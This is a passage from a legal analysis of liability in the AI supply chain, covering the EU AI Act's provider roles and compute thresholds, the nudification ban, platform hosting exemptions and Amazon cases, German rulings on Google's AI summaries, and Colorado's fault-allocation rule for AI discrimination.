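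Together, the draft and the exception mean that the duty to cooperate rarely applies to providers of general-purpose systems. If A fails to exclude high-risk uses, its system is itself high-risk and A has the full list of duties. If A excludes them clearly enough to avoid that, it will usually meet the condition for the exception too. The duty still applies to makers of specialised products who never considered a high-risk use, and to a provider that calls its system unsuitable for medicine in its present form but allows customers to adapt it. It also applies where a customer relabels or modifies a system that was high-risk from the start.

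C has another way to get A's information if it builds on A's model rather than A's finished system. The exception in Article 25(2) concerns AI systems, so it does not remove A's duty as a model provider to explain the model's capabilities and limitations to firms that build on it. Article 25(4) has no similar exception for suppliers. If A fails in its duties as a model provider, C can complain to the AI Office. But A could reply that it never agreed to supply a medical system and that C obtained the model in breach of contract.

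C's rights may therefore depend on whether it bought a model or a system, which is often unclear. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found about twice as many definitions of systems as of models, and no clear boundary between the two. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. On that definition, a hosted chatbot is a system and a downloadable file of weights is a model. API access is closer to a system, though companies usually advertise it as access to a model.

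The same boundary can decide who is at fault. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed the application's developers, not the underlying model, because it found that other components of the system had elicited the behaviour.

On balance the exception is too broad. It reasonably excuses A from giving technical access and staff time to a customer that broke the rules, but it is much less reasonable to excuse A from passing on a failure it already knows about, since doing so takes almost no effort and could prevent an injury. The exception also applies regardless of what A learns later. If A discovers what C is doing and keeps collecting C's fees, A could stop the use and is sharing in the profit from it, so its clause has become a formality. A better rule would make A choose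 at that point between cutting C off and cooperating.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a model provider

The three events in Article 25(1) concern systems. For models, the Commission set out a separate test in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI. A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is that the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original model.

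If A trained its model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is:

5 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 1.67 × 10²⁵ operations

B is far below the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). If A's model has 200 billion parameters and B trains it on 50 million tokens of medical text, B uses about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. B would have to use roughly 280,000 times that many to become a provider.

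Developers often keep their training computation secret, so the guidelines set a fallback threshold for modifiers who cannot know or estimate the original figure. If the original model poses systemic risk, that threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A's secrecy would lower the threshold for its customers by a factor of five. A firm that used 10²⁵ operations to modify the model would be a provider only if A kept its figure secret, even though the modified model would be the same either way.

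Computation has advantages as a measure. A firm can calculate it before training starts, a regulator can check it against bills for computing time, and a very large training run usually changes what a model can do. A high threshold also spares thousands of small firms from writing documentation for minor adjustments. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first and said it might change it.

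The one-third threshold is a poor measure of changed risk. Research cited by Williams and colleagues found that fine-tuning that uses a tiny fraction of the original training compute can weaken a model's safeguards. Connecting a model to new tools can also make it more capable without any training. Neither change comes near the threshold. Yet a firm could become a provider by using enough compute to make a model better at Estonian poetry, which would add little risk.

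A relative threshold also rises with the compute used to train the original model. A firm that trained a new model with 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations would pass the Act's 10²⁵ threshold for presumed systemic risk. A firm that used the same amount to modify A's model would stay below 1.67 × 10²⁵ and would not become a provider under the indicative test. There seems to be little reason for regulators to be less concerned about the second firm's work, particularly since it began with a model more powerful than the first firm's.

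Any fixed line gives firms a reason to stop just short of it. A firm that planned to use 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations could cut its training by 11% and avoid the role, with hardly any difference in the result. Two firms could also modify the model one after the other, each staying under a third. More commonly, a firm might use instructions, databases and tools instead of further training, because these don't count as training computation. That could improve safety, since C can inspect and reverse a change to its instructions more easily than B can undo fine-tuning. But safety would suffer if a firm avoided fine-tuning for legal reasons when it was the safer way to fix a fault.

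The incentive is modest for most models, because a modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for its modification, such as adding its new training data to the existing documentation. It is stronger for systemic-risk models, where the new provider also takes on evaluation, risk reduction and incident reporting. A better rule would keep the computation threshold as a backstop and also treat a firm as a provider if it removes safeguards or measurably raises a dangerous capability. That test would be harder to apply, but it would at least be based on the change in risk that the guidelines are concerned with.

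### The ban on nudification systems

Since 2 December 2026, the regulation amending the Act has banned AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban has separate conditions for providers and deployers.

A provider breaks the ban if it supplies a system intended to make such material. It also breaks the ban if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system without significant technical modification. The safeguards must reliably prevent that outcome, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct any misuse that the provider observes or others report. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material.

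If an ordinary typed request can reliably make a photo editor undress a person in an uploaded photograph, the company that sells the editor must take effective measures against this, such as filtering requests and checking the finished images. An advertising agency that uses the same editor to change the colour of a jacket does not break the ban, even if the editor lacks safeguards and the agency could have found this out. The agency also does not break the ban if the editor produces a nude image by accident.

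The provider's half of this rule depends on capacity. According to the recitals, safeguards should be reasonable for the specific system and in line with the state of the art, and a provider that keeps effective control through a website might be expected to follow up on misuse. Which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, including whether it was open source. This is realistic, but it repeats a problem with the capacity test, since a company that gives up control has fewer duties afterwards. The requirement to have adequate safeguards at release partly offsets this.

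A disclaimer is much less effective here than under Article 25(2). The recitals mention usage restrictions as one possible safeguard, but safeguards must demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, which a sentence in the terms of service is unlikely to do. The maximum fine is also higher, at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

The deployer's half of the ban depends on intention and does not cover personal use. Someone at home who uses AI to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph is acting in a personal capacity and is not a "deployer", so the Act's ban on use does not apply, though criminal law may. This makes the provider's duty more important, because it is the part of the ban that can stop private misuse before it happens.

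The contrast with high-risk systems is reasonable because legislators could describe this harm in advance, and providers already know of filters and other measures against it. No developer could prepare a general chatbot in the same way for every medical, legal and industrial purpose. That justifies leaving the medical safeguards to C, but it does not justify A's silence about a known failure, since reporting one requires no foresight.

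### The medicines assistant under the AI Act

Suppose C adapts A's general system, including B's fine-tuned version of the model, and gives it the purpose of advising clinicians on doses. Under EU medical device law, software that provides information for treatment decisions normally needs assessment by an outside body. The assistant would therefore be high-risk under Annex I, and C would become its provider through the third event in Article 25(1). A would no longer be the provider of that specific system but would remain the provider of its general-purpose model.

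How the Act treats the wrong dose depends on where the mistake began. If A's model mishandled the units, a regulator would first examine C's testing and the accuracy of C's system. A is also in breach if it knew of the fault and did not tell C, unless A had clearly ruled out high-risk use, in which case Article 25(2) requires nothing of it. If D told its staff, against C's instructions, that they no longer needed to look doses up, D failed in its own duties as deployer.

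B has the lightest duties, even though a misprint in its data may have caused the error and B was the firm best placed to find it. B is far below the computation threshold, so it is not a model provider. If it supplies only a fine-tuned model rather than a complete system, its one clear duty is to make a written agreement with C under Article 25(4). Since B is arguably neither a provider nor an operator, a regulator may be unable to fine it even if it refuses. C would have to obtain B's data records and test results by contract. If B instead sold a finished system with an interface for medical questions, it might itself be the provider of a high-risk system.

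These high-risk duties do not apply to the assistant until 2 August 2028. If the first unit of a product is lawfully on the market before then, that unit and later copies of the same type are exempt until the design changes significantly. C therefore has a reason to launch in July 2028 rather than September. It is uncertain whether an update to A's model would count as a significant change in the design of C's assistant. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include an assistant made for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

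The duties for medical devices may also shrink. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where other EU product safety laws already give equal or better protection, and in those cases it may limit many of the Act's requirements, including those in Article 25.

Guidance on the roles is still incomplete. The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026, and businesses had until 23 July to suggest changes, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The law firm thought the draft would classify more AI systems in regulated products as high-risk than companies had assumed. The draft is not binding, and it leaves Article 25 to separate guidelines on the value chain, which the Commission was still preparing in May. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear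 guidelines* also lists planned guidelines on substantial modification. The amended Act requires guidelines on Articles 25 and 26 but sets no deadline for them.

Those guidelines will have to address awkward drafting in Article 25(2). The paragraph releases the first provider from the provider's role and requires it to cooperate with the new provider, but it also states that "this paragraph shall not apply" when the first provider has ruled out high-risk use. Read literally, A's exclusion of high-risk use would cancel both its release and its duty to cooperate, leaving A and C as providers of the same system. Legislators probably did not intend this, since the rest of the exception mentions only cooperation and documentation, but C's lawyers would have good reason to argue it.

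## Platform law: hosts, marketplaces and AI-written answers

Under the AI Act, C will have to test its medicines assistant before selling it. Companies that store other people's material have a much lighter duty. They generally don't have to inspect it in advance, and must act only once they learn that a particular item is illegal. Whether firms in the AI supply chain can claim the same treatment depends largely on whether the harmful material came from someone else.

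### When a host has to act

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation, covers services that carry or store what their users supply. Web hosts, video sites and online marketplaces count as hosts. Article 6(1), reprinted in Eduverse's *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring*, protects hosts from liability under certain conditions.

The information must come from a user who asked the host to store it. A newspaper can't use the exemption for an article by its own reporter, but may be able to use it for a comment that a reader posts underneath.

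A host also loses the protection if it has actual knowledge of the illegality or, where someone claims damages, if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. It can gain this knowledge from its own investigations or from notices people send it, according to recital 22 in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II*. Article 16 requires every host to accept notices electronically. A notice counts as knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

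A host that knows of illegal material can still keep its protection by promptly removing the material or blocking access to it. The regulation sets no deadline in hours.

Suppose someone uploads a pirated film on Monday, the studio reports its exact address on Thursday, and the site deletes it on Friday. The site owes no damages, though thousands of people may have watched the film. If it ignores the notice for a month, it loses its exemption for that film but not for the other files it stores. The studio must then show that another law makes the site liable, because the exemption is only a defence. A court can order the site to remove the film whether or not the exemption applies.

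The exemption is a capacity test in which the duty begins only when the host learns of the illegal material. The site could always have deleted the film, but it did not know the film was there until Thursday. Article 8 forbids any general duty to monitor, so the site was not at fault for failing to look. This gives hosts a reason to stay ignorant. Article 7 weakens that reason a little, because a host doesn't lose the exemption merely by searching for illegal material in good faith.

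Hosts can also lose protection by becoming too involved with the content they host. Under EU case law, according to *Platform Responsibility in the European Union*, protection depends on whether a host played a "neutral role" or an "active role". In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice held that eBay could lose its protection for offers it had helped to promote or present to best effect. Van de Kerkhof, in *To Host or Not to Host*, argues for narrower protection because it seems to be widening even though hosts now have sophisticated systems for moderating content. The argument is strong for a video site that already scans every upload, but weaker for a small company that rents out server space.

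The largest services have duties that do not depend on a notice. The threshold for this group is 10% of Europe's 450 million consumers, or 45 million people, according to Eurojust (2024), the EU's agency for judicial cooperation. Under Articles 34 and 35, these services must assess at least once a year how their design and use could spread illegal content or harm children, public health or elections, and must reduce those risks. A video site might have to change how it recommends videos even if no single video is illegal. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. AI services can also be this large. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search feature alone.

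### Marketplaces that look like the seller

Article 6(3) removes the exemption from some marketplaces when consumers bring claims under consumer protection law. It applies where an average consumer would believe that the marketplace is the supplier or controls the supplier, which is the condition that the Product Liability Directive borrowed. The recitals give examples, such as a marketplace that hides the trader's identity until after the sale or markets the product in its own name.

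Article 6(3) of the Digital Services Act is an outcome test that depends on the impression the marketplace gives, not on whether it could have inspected the goods. The article does not itself create a claim. The Act leaves consumer and product safety law in place, as the European consumer organisation BEUC (2023) explains, so the buyer has to find a claim there.

The Court of Justice used a similar test for trade marks in 2022, after the shoemaker Christian Louboutin sued Amazon over other merchants' red-soled shoes. As LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, summarises the judgment, a marketplace may itself be using a trade mark if shoppers connect the goods with the marketplace's business. Shoppers are more likely to make that connection if the marketplace displays its own and other merchants' goods in the same way, under its own logo, and also stores and ships the merchants' goods.

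### Whether Amazon is a seller

In most American states, anyone in the business of selling a defective product can be strictly liable for the injuries it causes, even if another company made it. Courts have disagreed about whether this rule covers Amazon when the goods belong to an outside merchant.

Heather Oberdorf bought a dog collar through Amazon from a merchant called the Furry Gang. When her dog lunged, the collar broke and the leash sprang back into her face, blinding her in one eye. Neither she nor Amazon could find the merchant. In 2019 a federal appeals court applied Pennsylvania's four considerations for deciding who counts as a seller:

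- whether Amazon was the only firm in the chain from which she could get compensation;
- whether liability would encourage safety;
- whether Amazon was better placed than shoppers to keep defective goods out of circulation; and
- whether it could spread the cost of claims.

The majority found that all four favoured Oberdorf. Amazon could remove any listing, and its terms required merchants to communicate with customers through its site. It could also recover the cost of claims through its fees. For example, if one item in a million caused a $1,000,000 injury, an extra dollar per sale would cover the claims.

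The full appeals court cancelled the ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, and then asked Pennsylvania's supreme court to interpret the state's law. The parties settled in 2020 before that court could answer.

*Bolger* has lasted longer. Angela Bolger suffered severe burns when a replacement laptop battery exploded. She had bought it through Amazon from a Hong Kong company trading as E-Life. Amazon had stored the battery and shipped it in an Amazon box. It had also set the terms of the sale, taken her payment and controlled the merchant's contact with her. In 2020 a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable because it had been "pivotal" in bringing the battery to her.

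| Case | Product | Did Amazon store and ship it? | Could Amazon be strictly liable as a seller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Erie Insurance*, 2019 (Maryland law) | Headlamp that started a house fire | Yes | No |
| *Oberdorf*, 2019 (Pennsylvania law, later vacated) | Dog collar | No | Yes |
| *Bolger*, 2020 (California) | Laptop battery | Yes | Yes |
| *Stiner*, 2020 (Ohio) | Caffeine powder that killed a teenager | No | No |
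| *Loomis*, 2021 (California) | Hoverboard that caught fire | No | Yes |
| *McMillan*, 2021 (Texas) | Remote control whose battery a toddler swallowed | Yes | No |

Amazon's physical control of the goods does not explain these results, since the company stored and shipped the products in two of its three wins and only one of its three losses. The *Erie* and *McMillan* courts asked instead whether Amazon had ever owned the product. Amazon had not, because its contracts left ownership with the merchant until the sale.

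An ownership rule is predictable, and it keeps strict liability away from delivery companies and credit card issuers, which also facilitate sales. The Texas court was interpreting a statute, which gave it less freedom than the California court had. But Amazon writes the contracts that determine who owns the goods, so the rule lets it choose whether to be liable. The reasons in *Oberdorf* and *Bolger* are better because they concern safety and compensation: who can remove a dangerous product, who can pressure its maker, and who will be there to pay.

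Those reasons also combine the two tests. Amazon's power over listings concerns its capacity to prevent harm, whereas its ability to pay would justify liability even for a defect it could not have found. A cloud company that sells access to other firms' AI models resembles Amazon in both respects if it can remove a model from its catalogue and has more money than the model's developer.

Regulators can impose duties on a marketplace without deciding whether it must compensate buyers. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission ruled that Amazon was the distributor of certain hazardous goods it had stored and shipped for other merchants, and so had to help recall them. Amazon sued to overturn the decision in 2025.

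### Russmedia and checks before publication

The Court of Justice's *Russmedia* judgment of 2 December 2025 (case C-492/23) concerned harm that prompt removal could not prevent. In 2018 an unknown person posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia, falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services. It used her photographs and phone number without her consent. Russmedia deleted the advertisement less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had copied it and kept it online.

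Russmedia had a good defence under the hosting exemption, because it had not written the advertisement and removed it quickly. But the woman also relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which gives special protection to information about a person's sex life.

The court held that Russmedia, together with the person who placed the advertisement, was a "controller" of the personal data in it, meaning a party that decides why and how the data is processed. Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and its terms let it copy, modify and pass on what users posted. It also allowed people to advertise anonymously.

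Before publishing advertisements, a marketplace must, as a controller, use suitable technical and organisational measures to identify those that contain sensitive personal data and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse to publish the advertisement unless the person described has explicitly consented or another legal exception applies. It must also take security measures to prevent other sites from copying such advertisements unlawfully.

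The hosting exemption does not override these data protection duties, because EU law treats the two separately. The case concerned the exemption in the older E-Commerce Directive, and that directive excluded questions covered by data protection law. The Digital Services Act also leaves data protection law unaffected, so the same argument should apply to the hosting exemption in its Article 6.

The facts justify a duty before publication, since even an hour's delay was too long. The duty also fits Russmedia's role, because a company that reserves the right to reuse an advertisement cannot convincingly call itself a mere storage service. But the court's solution is demanding. A marketplace can hardly find the sensitive advertisements without screening all of them, although the court said the checks did not amount to general monitoring. Small sites may refuse anything doubtful, and people with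 good reasons for anonymity will have to identify themselves.

### Section 230 and text written by a model

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects American websites more strongly than European law protects hosts. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this protection continues even after the service learns that a post is defamatory. American websites can therefore often ignore a notice that would end a European host's exemption from liability. The main exceptions include federal criminal law, intellectual property and certain claims about sex trafficking.

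A service has no protection for information it creates itself. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a service and its user can both be responsible for the same text. In a 2008 case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, a federal appeals court asked whether the site had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. It lost protection for those questions but kept it for what users wrote in an open comment box.

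Amazon raised Section 230 as a defence in *Oberdorf* and *Bolger*. The *Oberdorf* court accepted the defence for claims that Amazon should have added warnings to the merchant's listing, but not for claims about selling a defective collar. In *Bolger*, the California court rejected the defence because the claim depended on Amazon's part in the sale, not on the text of the listing.

A company can seek protection for a model's answers by arguing that the information came from other people. The model learned from their writing, a user's question prompted the answer, and the software may only have summarised web pages. Courts have protected search engines that display extracts from other sites, and a summary might seem like a longer extract.

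That argument works best when the model repeats a source accurately. If a website falsely calls a man a thief and the model quotes it, the accusation came from somebody else. The argument is very weak when the model invents the accusation, because nobody else provided it. The company also trained the model and decided how it should answer, which looks like responsibility "in part". Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said it was not meant to cover generative AI. In a 2023 Supreme Court hearing about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested the law would not protect AI-generated content.

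Decisions on related technology have moved in the same direction. In 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a claim by the mining magnate Andrew Forrest over fraudulent Facebook advertisements that used his image. Forrest alleged that Meta's advertising tools had helped to shape the advertisements, and the judge could not decide at that stage whether the tools were neutral. Later that year, a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, in a case about a ten-year-old who died after the app showed her a video of a choking "challenge". Neither ruling decided whether a language model's text counts as its developer's own, and no American appeals court had decided that question by the end of 2025.

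Companies have often defended such cases on grounds other than Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without relying on Section 230. It found that the journalist could not reasonably have taken the story as fact, because he had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and soon established that the story was false. It also found no proof of fault or damage. Character.AI also did not rely on Section 230 in its first motion to dismiss the suit against it and Google.

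*Walters* also shows that little might change if AI companies had no immunity. Claimants would still have to prove every part of their case, which may be difficult if the only person who read the statement did not believe it.

### Google's AI summaries in the German courts

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich treated the words in an AI summary as Google's own and ordered the company to stop making false statements about a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries (LG München I, 2026).

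In January 2026 someone searched for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google displayed an "AI Overview", a machine-written summary. According to the summary, the company was known for dubious practices, lured people into subscriptions and often changed its name. The summary also included advice on what to do. A second search produced the further claim that the company billed customers based on phone calls that had never happened. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher. Google's AI had confused the publisher with other businesses.

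The publisher's lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

Google's main defence was that it ran a search engine that automatically displayed other people's information. It argued that it had not adopted this information as its own, because the links showed users where it came from. German law requires a search engine to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation, and Google said the complaints had not shown one. It also pointed to bad customer reviews of the publisher. Finally, it said that the disputed text no longer appeared and that newer overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

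The court treated the overview as Google's own statement. Google's AI had put the material in its own words and order, and had made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google had offered the AI to the public, and only Google could influence its algorithms. This reasoning uses both tests, since offering the service is a way of taking responsibility and influence over the algorithms is a form of control.

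The special treatment of search engines did not help Google. Courts had spared search engines from checking every page because people could hardly use the internet without them, and because they had no contact with the pages' authors. The Munich court said people can manage without AI summaries, since ordinary links already make the internet usable. Google could also check a summary without contacting anyone, by comparing it with its source pages.

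The court also found it irrelevant that users could follow the links and discover the mistake. Newspapers are liable for false headlines even if the article inside corrects them, and the overview was a complete answer with no warning that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be little use if everyone had to check every link. The ruling contrasts sharply with *Walters*, although the Georgia case depended partly on what one well-informed journalist actually believed.

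A further reason was that the publisher could not sue the linked websites, because they had never made the false claims. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, nobody would answer to the victims for a false statement that took investigation to disprove. This is a strong argument for the outcome test, and it applies to any AI system that invents facts.

The court therefore refused Google the hosting exemption in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act. Because the publisher had complained twice, the court did not decide whether Google would have had to check the overview before anyone complained, which makes the ruling narrower than it may appear. It was only an interim injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach and no damages. The publisher lost on two points, one of them a statement that it worked with a debt collector, which it had not shown to be false. Reuters' *Google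 to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal and that the company described the errors as specific and narrow.

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II took a different view of the same technology. A perfume company had complained that Google's AI answers named its trade marks when users asked for cheaper imitations. Under EU trade mark law, a party can use a mark unlawfully only if it can direct that use, and therefore stop it. The court found that Google lacked this control because the content depended on what other people had published and on the patterns the AI found in it. It also thought ordinary users would recognise the answers as a new format for search results rather than as Google's own content.

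Differences between the cases explain part of the disagreement. The perfume company did not complain about invented facts, and it expressly did not argue that Google had failed to act after a warning. Liability under trade mark law also depends on whether Google used the marks in its own commercial communication, which is separate from whether it made a false statement.

The courts do conflict on control, however, and the Munich court has the better argument. Google chose the model and how it would use sources, and it could stop showing summaries for searches that pair a business's name with an accusation of fraud. Nobody at Google chose the sentence about scams, but if control required choosing each sentence, no company would ever control a language model.

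Lawyers have drawn opposite conclusions from these rulings. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the German law firm Grünecker, finds the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works. It warns that treating every answer as the company's own statement could greatly expand liability and encourage companies to block too much. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) sees the courts converging on the Munich approach. It cites a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's fabrication and an unfair-competition judgment from a higher court in Hamm, which allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. It also cites a Frankfurt decision which, according to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, accepted that false AI search text could unlawfully obstruct competition under certain conditions. Vetrugno overstates the convergence, because he does not discuss Berlin.

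The regional court in Aachen has since followed Munich. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes its order of 24 September about AI Mode, Google's conversational search. AI Mode had wrongly attributed another former professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. He asked Google to delete the text on 28 August, but Google refused, and a lawyer's letter in September also failed. The court stressed that Google knew of the complaint and could easily have checked it, because its own AI would have found the mistake if Google had given it the doctor's objections.

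That last suggestion is risky. Language models often drop a claim when someone confidently objects to it, so a convicted fraudster might get the AI to withdraw a true statement. Comparing the statement with its sources, as the Munich court proposed, is safer and would have worked in both cases.

### Sites that host models

Hugging Face and Civitai let people upload AI models for others to download. A site that only stores these files closely resembles a video-sharing site, because users supplied the models and the site had no part in training them. The hosting exemption should therefore apply.

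A developer that trains a model and runs it for customers is in a different position because its model writes the answer, even though the customer supplies the question and perhaps some documents. If A stores a customer's files, it may be a host for those files, but that doesn't make it a host for what its model writes about them. The Munich court's reasoning fits A well, since A both offers and controls the model.

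The Munich judgment applies less clearly to an integrator like C. Vetrugno concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is responsible for the system's output, but Google had both introduced the AI and controlled its algorithms. C offers its assistant under its own name but can't change A's model. A court could still hold C responsible because C chose the model and can check its answers, but the judgment doesn't settle whether it should.

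Some sites that store models also run them, so users can generate images without downloading anything. These sites did not train the models, but they can filter requests, check the results and switch a model off. Their ability to prevent harm from the images they generate is much closer to A's than to a storage service's, so their duties for those images should also be closer to A's.

Sites that host AI models in the EU already have to accept notices about illegal content. A model made to produce sexual images of a real woman without her consent is a fairly easy case, especially if its name and sample pictures show what it is for. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins and colleagues at Oxford found nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of identifiable people. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the models depicted women. The uploader may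 be anonymous, but the site is easy to find and can delete the file in minutes.

A notice is much less useful against a general model that some people misuse. The model may not be illegal, in which case the site has no duty to remove it. Even if it is, the site might have to run hundreds of tests to confirm the allegation, which goes beyond recognising illegality without detailed examination. A model that converts units badly would be unlikely to count as illegal content, even if it were dangerous in a hospital.

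The main objection to relying on removal is that people who have copies of a model can upload it again. In 2024 Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image model, from Hugging Face, and other users uploaded their copies to the same site. A site can block exact copies by checking uploads against the original file's digital fingerprint, but a slight change to the weights produces a new fingerprint and leaves the model's behaviour nearly the same.

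How much good it does to remove a model from a hosting site depends on the harm. Suppose 1,000 people download a model in its first ten days, and another 9,000 would do so over the next three months. If the site removes it on the tenth day and a third of the later users find another copy, removal prevents 6,000 of the 10,000 downloads. If the model makes fake nude images of classmates, that could spare many people, because most users are casual and easily put off. If it helps to make a biological weapon, the first 1,000 users may include the one person who would build the weapon, and that person would still have the model after the site removed it.

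Notice-and-action duties for model sites are therefore worth having, but they suit common, smaller harms and not the most serious ones. Sites could also follow the approach in *Russmedia* by checking any model that its uploader describes as imitating a real person, and asking for proof of consent, before publishing it. That judgment concerned marketplace advertisements, so courts would have to decide whether a model made from someone's photographs raises the same data protection duties. The checks would miss uploaders who lie about what their models do, but casual users would have a harder time finding a model that doesn't come up in a search for the victim's name.

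C could not use the hosting exemption for the wrong dose. D's staff typed in a question, but C's program produced the answer, so the information that harmed the patient did not come from a user. If D had instead uploaded its own list of doses, with a misprint in it, C might be a host for the list, but not for the advice its assistant drew from it. The product liability claim would also concern the safety of C's software, not its storage of D's list, just as Bolger's claim concerned the battery and not the listing.

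## Colorado: dividing fault between developer and deployer

From 1 January 2027, Colorado courts are due to divide liability for AI discrimination between a system's developer and its deployer according to how much each was at fault. The rule covers only discrimination, so it would not help the patient who received a wrong dose. Suppose hospital D is in Colorado and uses a program from C to rank job applicants, and the program marks down people over 50. An applicant whom D rejects for this reason may have a claim against both C and D.

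### Two laws and a lawsuit

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States in May 2024. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* describes its central rule as a broad duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, those used in important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. Each firm had its own duty to protect people from discrimination by the system. C would have had to document its program's risks, while D would have had to run a risk management programme and assess the program's impact every year. A firm that did the listed tasks would be presumed to have taken reasonable care. This was close to the capacity test, because the tasks matched what each firm could do before anyone was harmed.

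The 2024 law never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. According to *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* (Dupree and Bates, 2026), the replacement removed the duty of care, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the state's attorney general. Under the new law, D must tell applicants that it uses such a program and explain a rejection within 30 days. D must also have a person reconsider the decision if the applicant asks and it is commercially reasonable to do so. C must tell D the program's purpose, its known limitations and the kinds of data C used to train it. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

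For now, the attorney general cannot enforce them either. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued on 9 April 2026 to block the 2024 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, xAI argued that the law forced developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice, and objected that it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. The federal government joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April, with the agreement of all three parties, a magistrate judge barred the attorney general from enforcing the law or any replacement passed in the same session.

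The bar covers every violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules to implement the law, and had not made it by mid-November. If the attorney general adopted the rules on 15 December, xAI would have until 12 January to file. D could then ignore its duties to applicants for the first weeks of 2027, and the attorney general could not penalise it for those weeks even if xAI lost.

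The new law requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January. His office published a draft in August and a revised one in October, and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The attorney general had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's suit might delay the law, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the start date.

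The court's order restrains only the attorney general. A rejected applicant can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and once the new law is in force, the court hearing that claim will have to follow that law's rule on fault.

### How the statute divides fault

Under section 6-1-1707 of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, courts allocate fault among developers and deployers "based on their relative fault for the violation". The rule applies to discrimination claims under state law where an AI system "materially influenced" the decision. The system's output must have been more than a trivial factor and must have affected the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people.

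The statute doesn't define relative fault or list what a court should consider. A jury might ask whether C tested its rankings for age bias, and whether D noticed that it had stopped interviewing anyone over 50. Comparing the firms' fault is hard because a firm can break discrimination law unintentionally, by using a method that disadvantages a protected group without a good enough reason. In such a case, the jury has to compare two firms that both thought the program was fair.

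A developer is liable under the section only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". Any one of these is enough, so developer C can be liable if its contract forbids deployer D to use the program for hiring but its website recommends that use. If C sold the program only to schedule interviews and D used its output to rank candidates, C is not liable under this section, even if C knew what D was doing and could have switched off the feature. This is an outcome test, under which C answers for the uses it chose to offer. The limit on liability also protects C if it failed to warn D that the scheduling data was unfit for ranking people, because the limit applies whether or not the developer supplied the required documentation.

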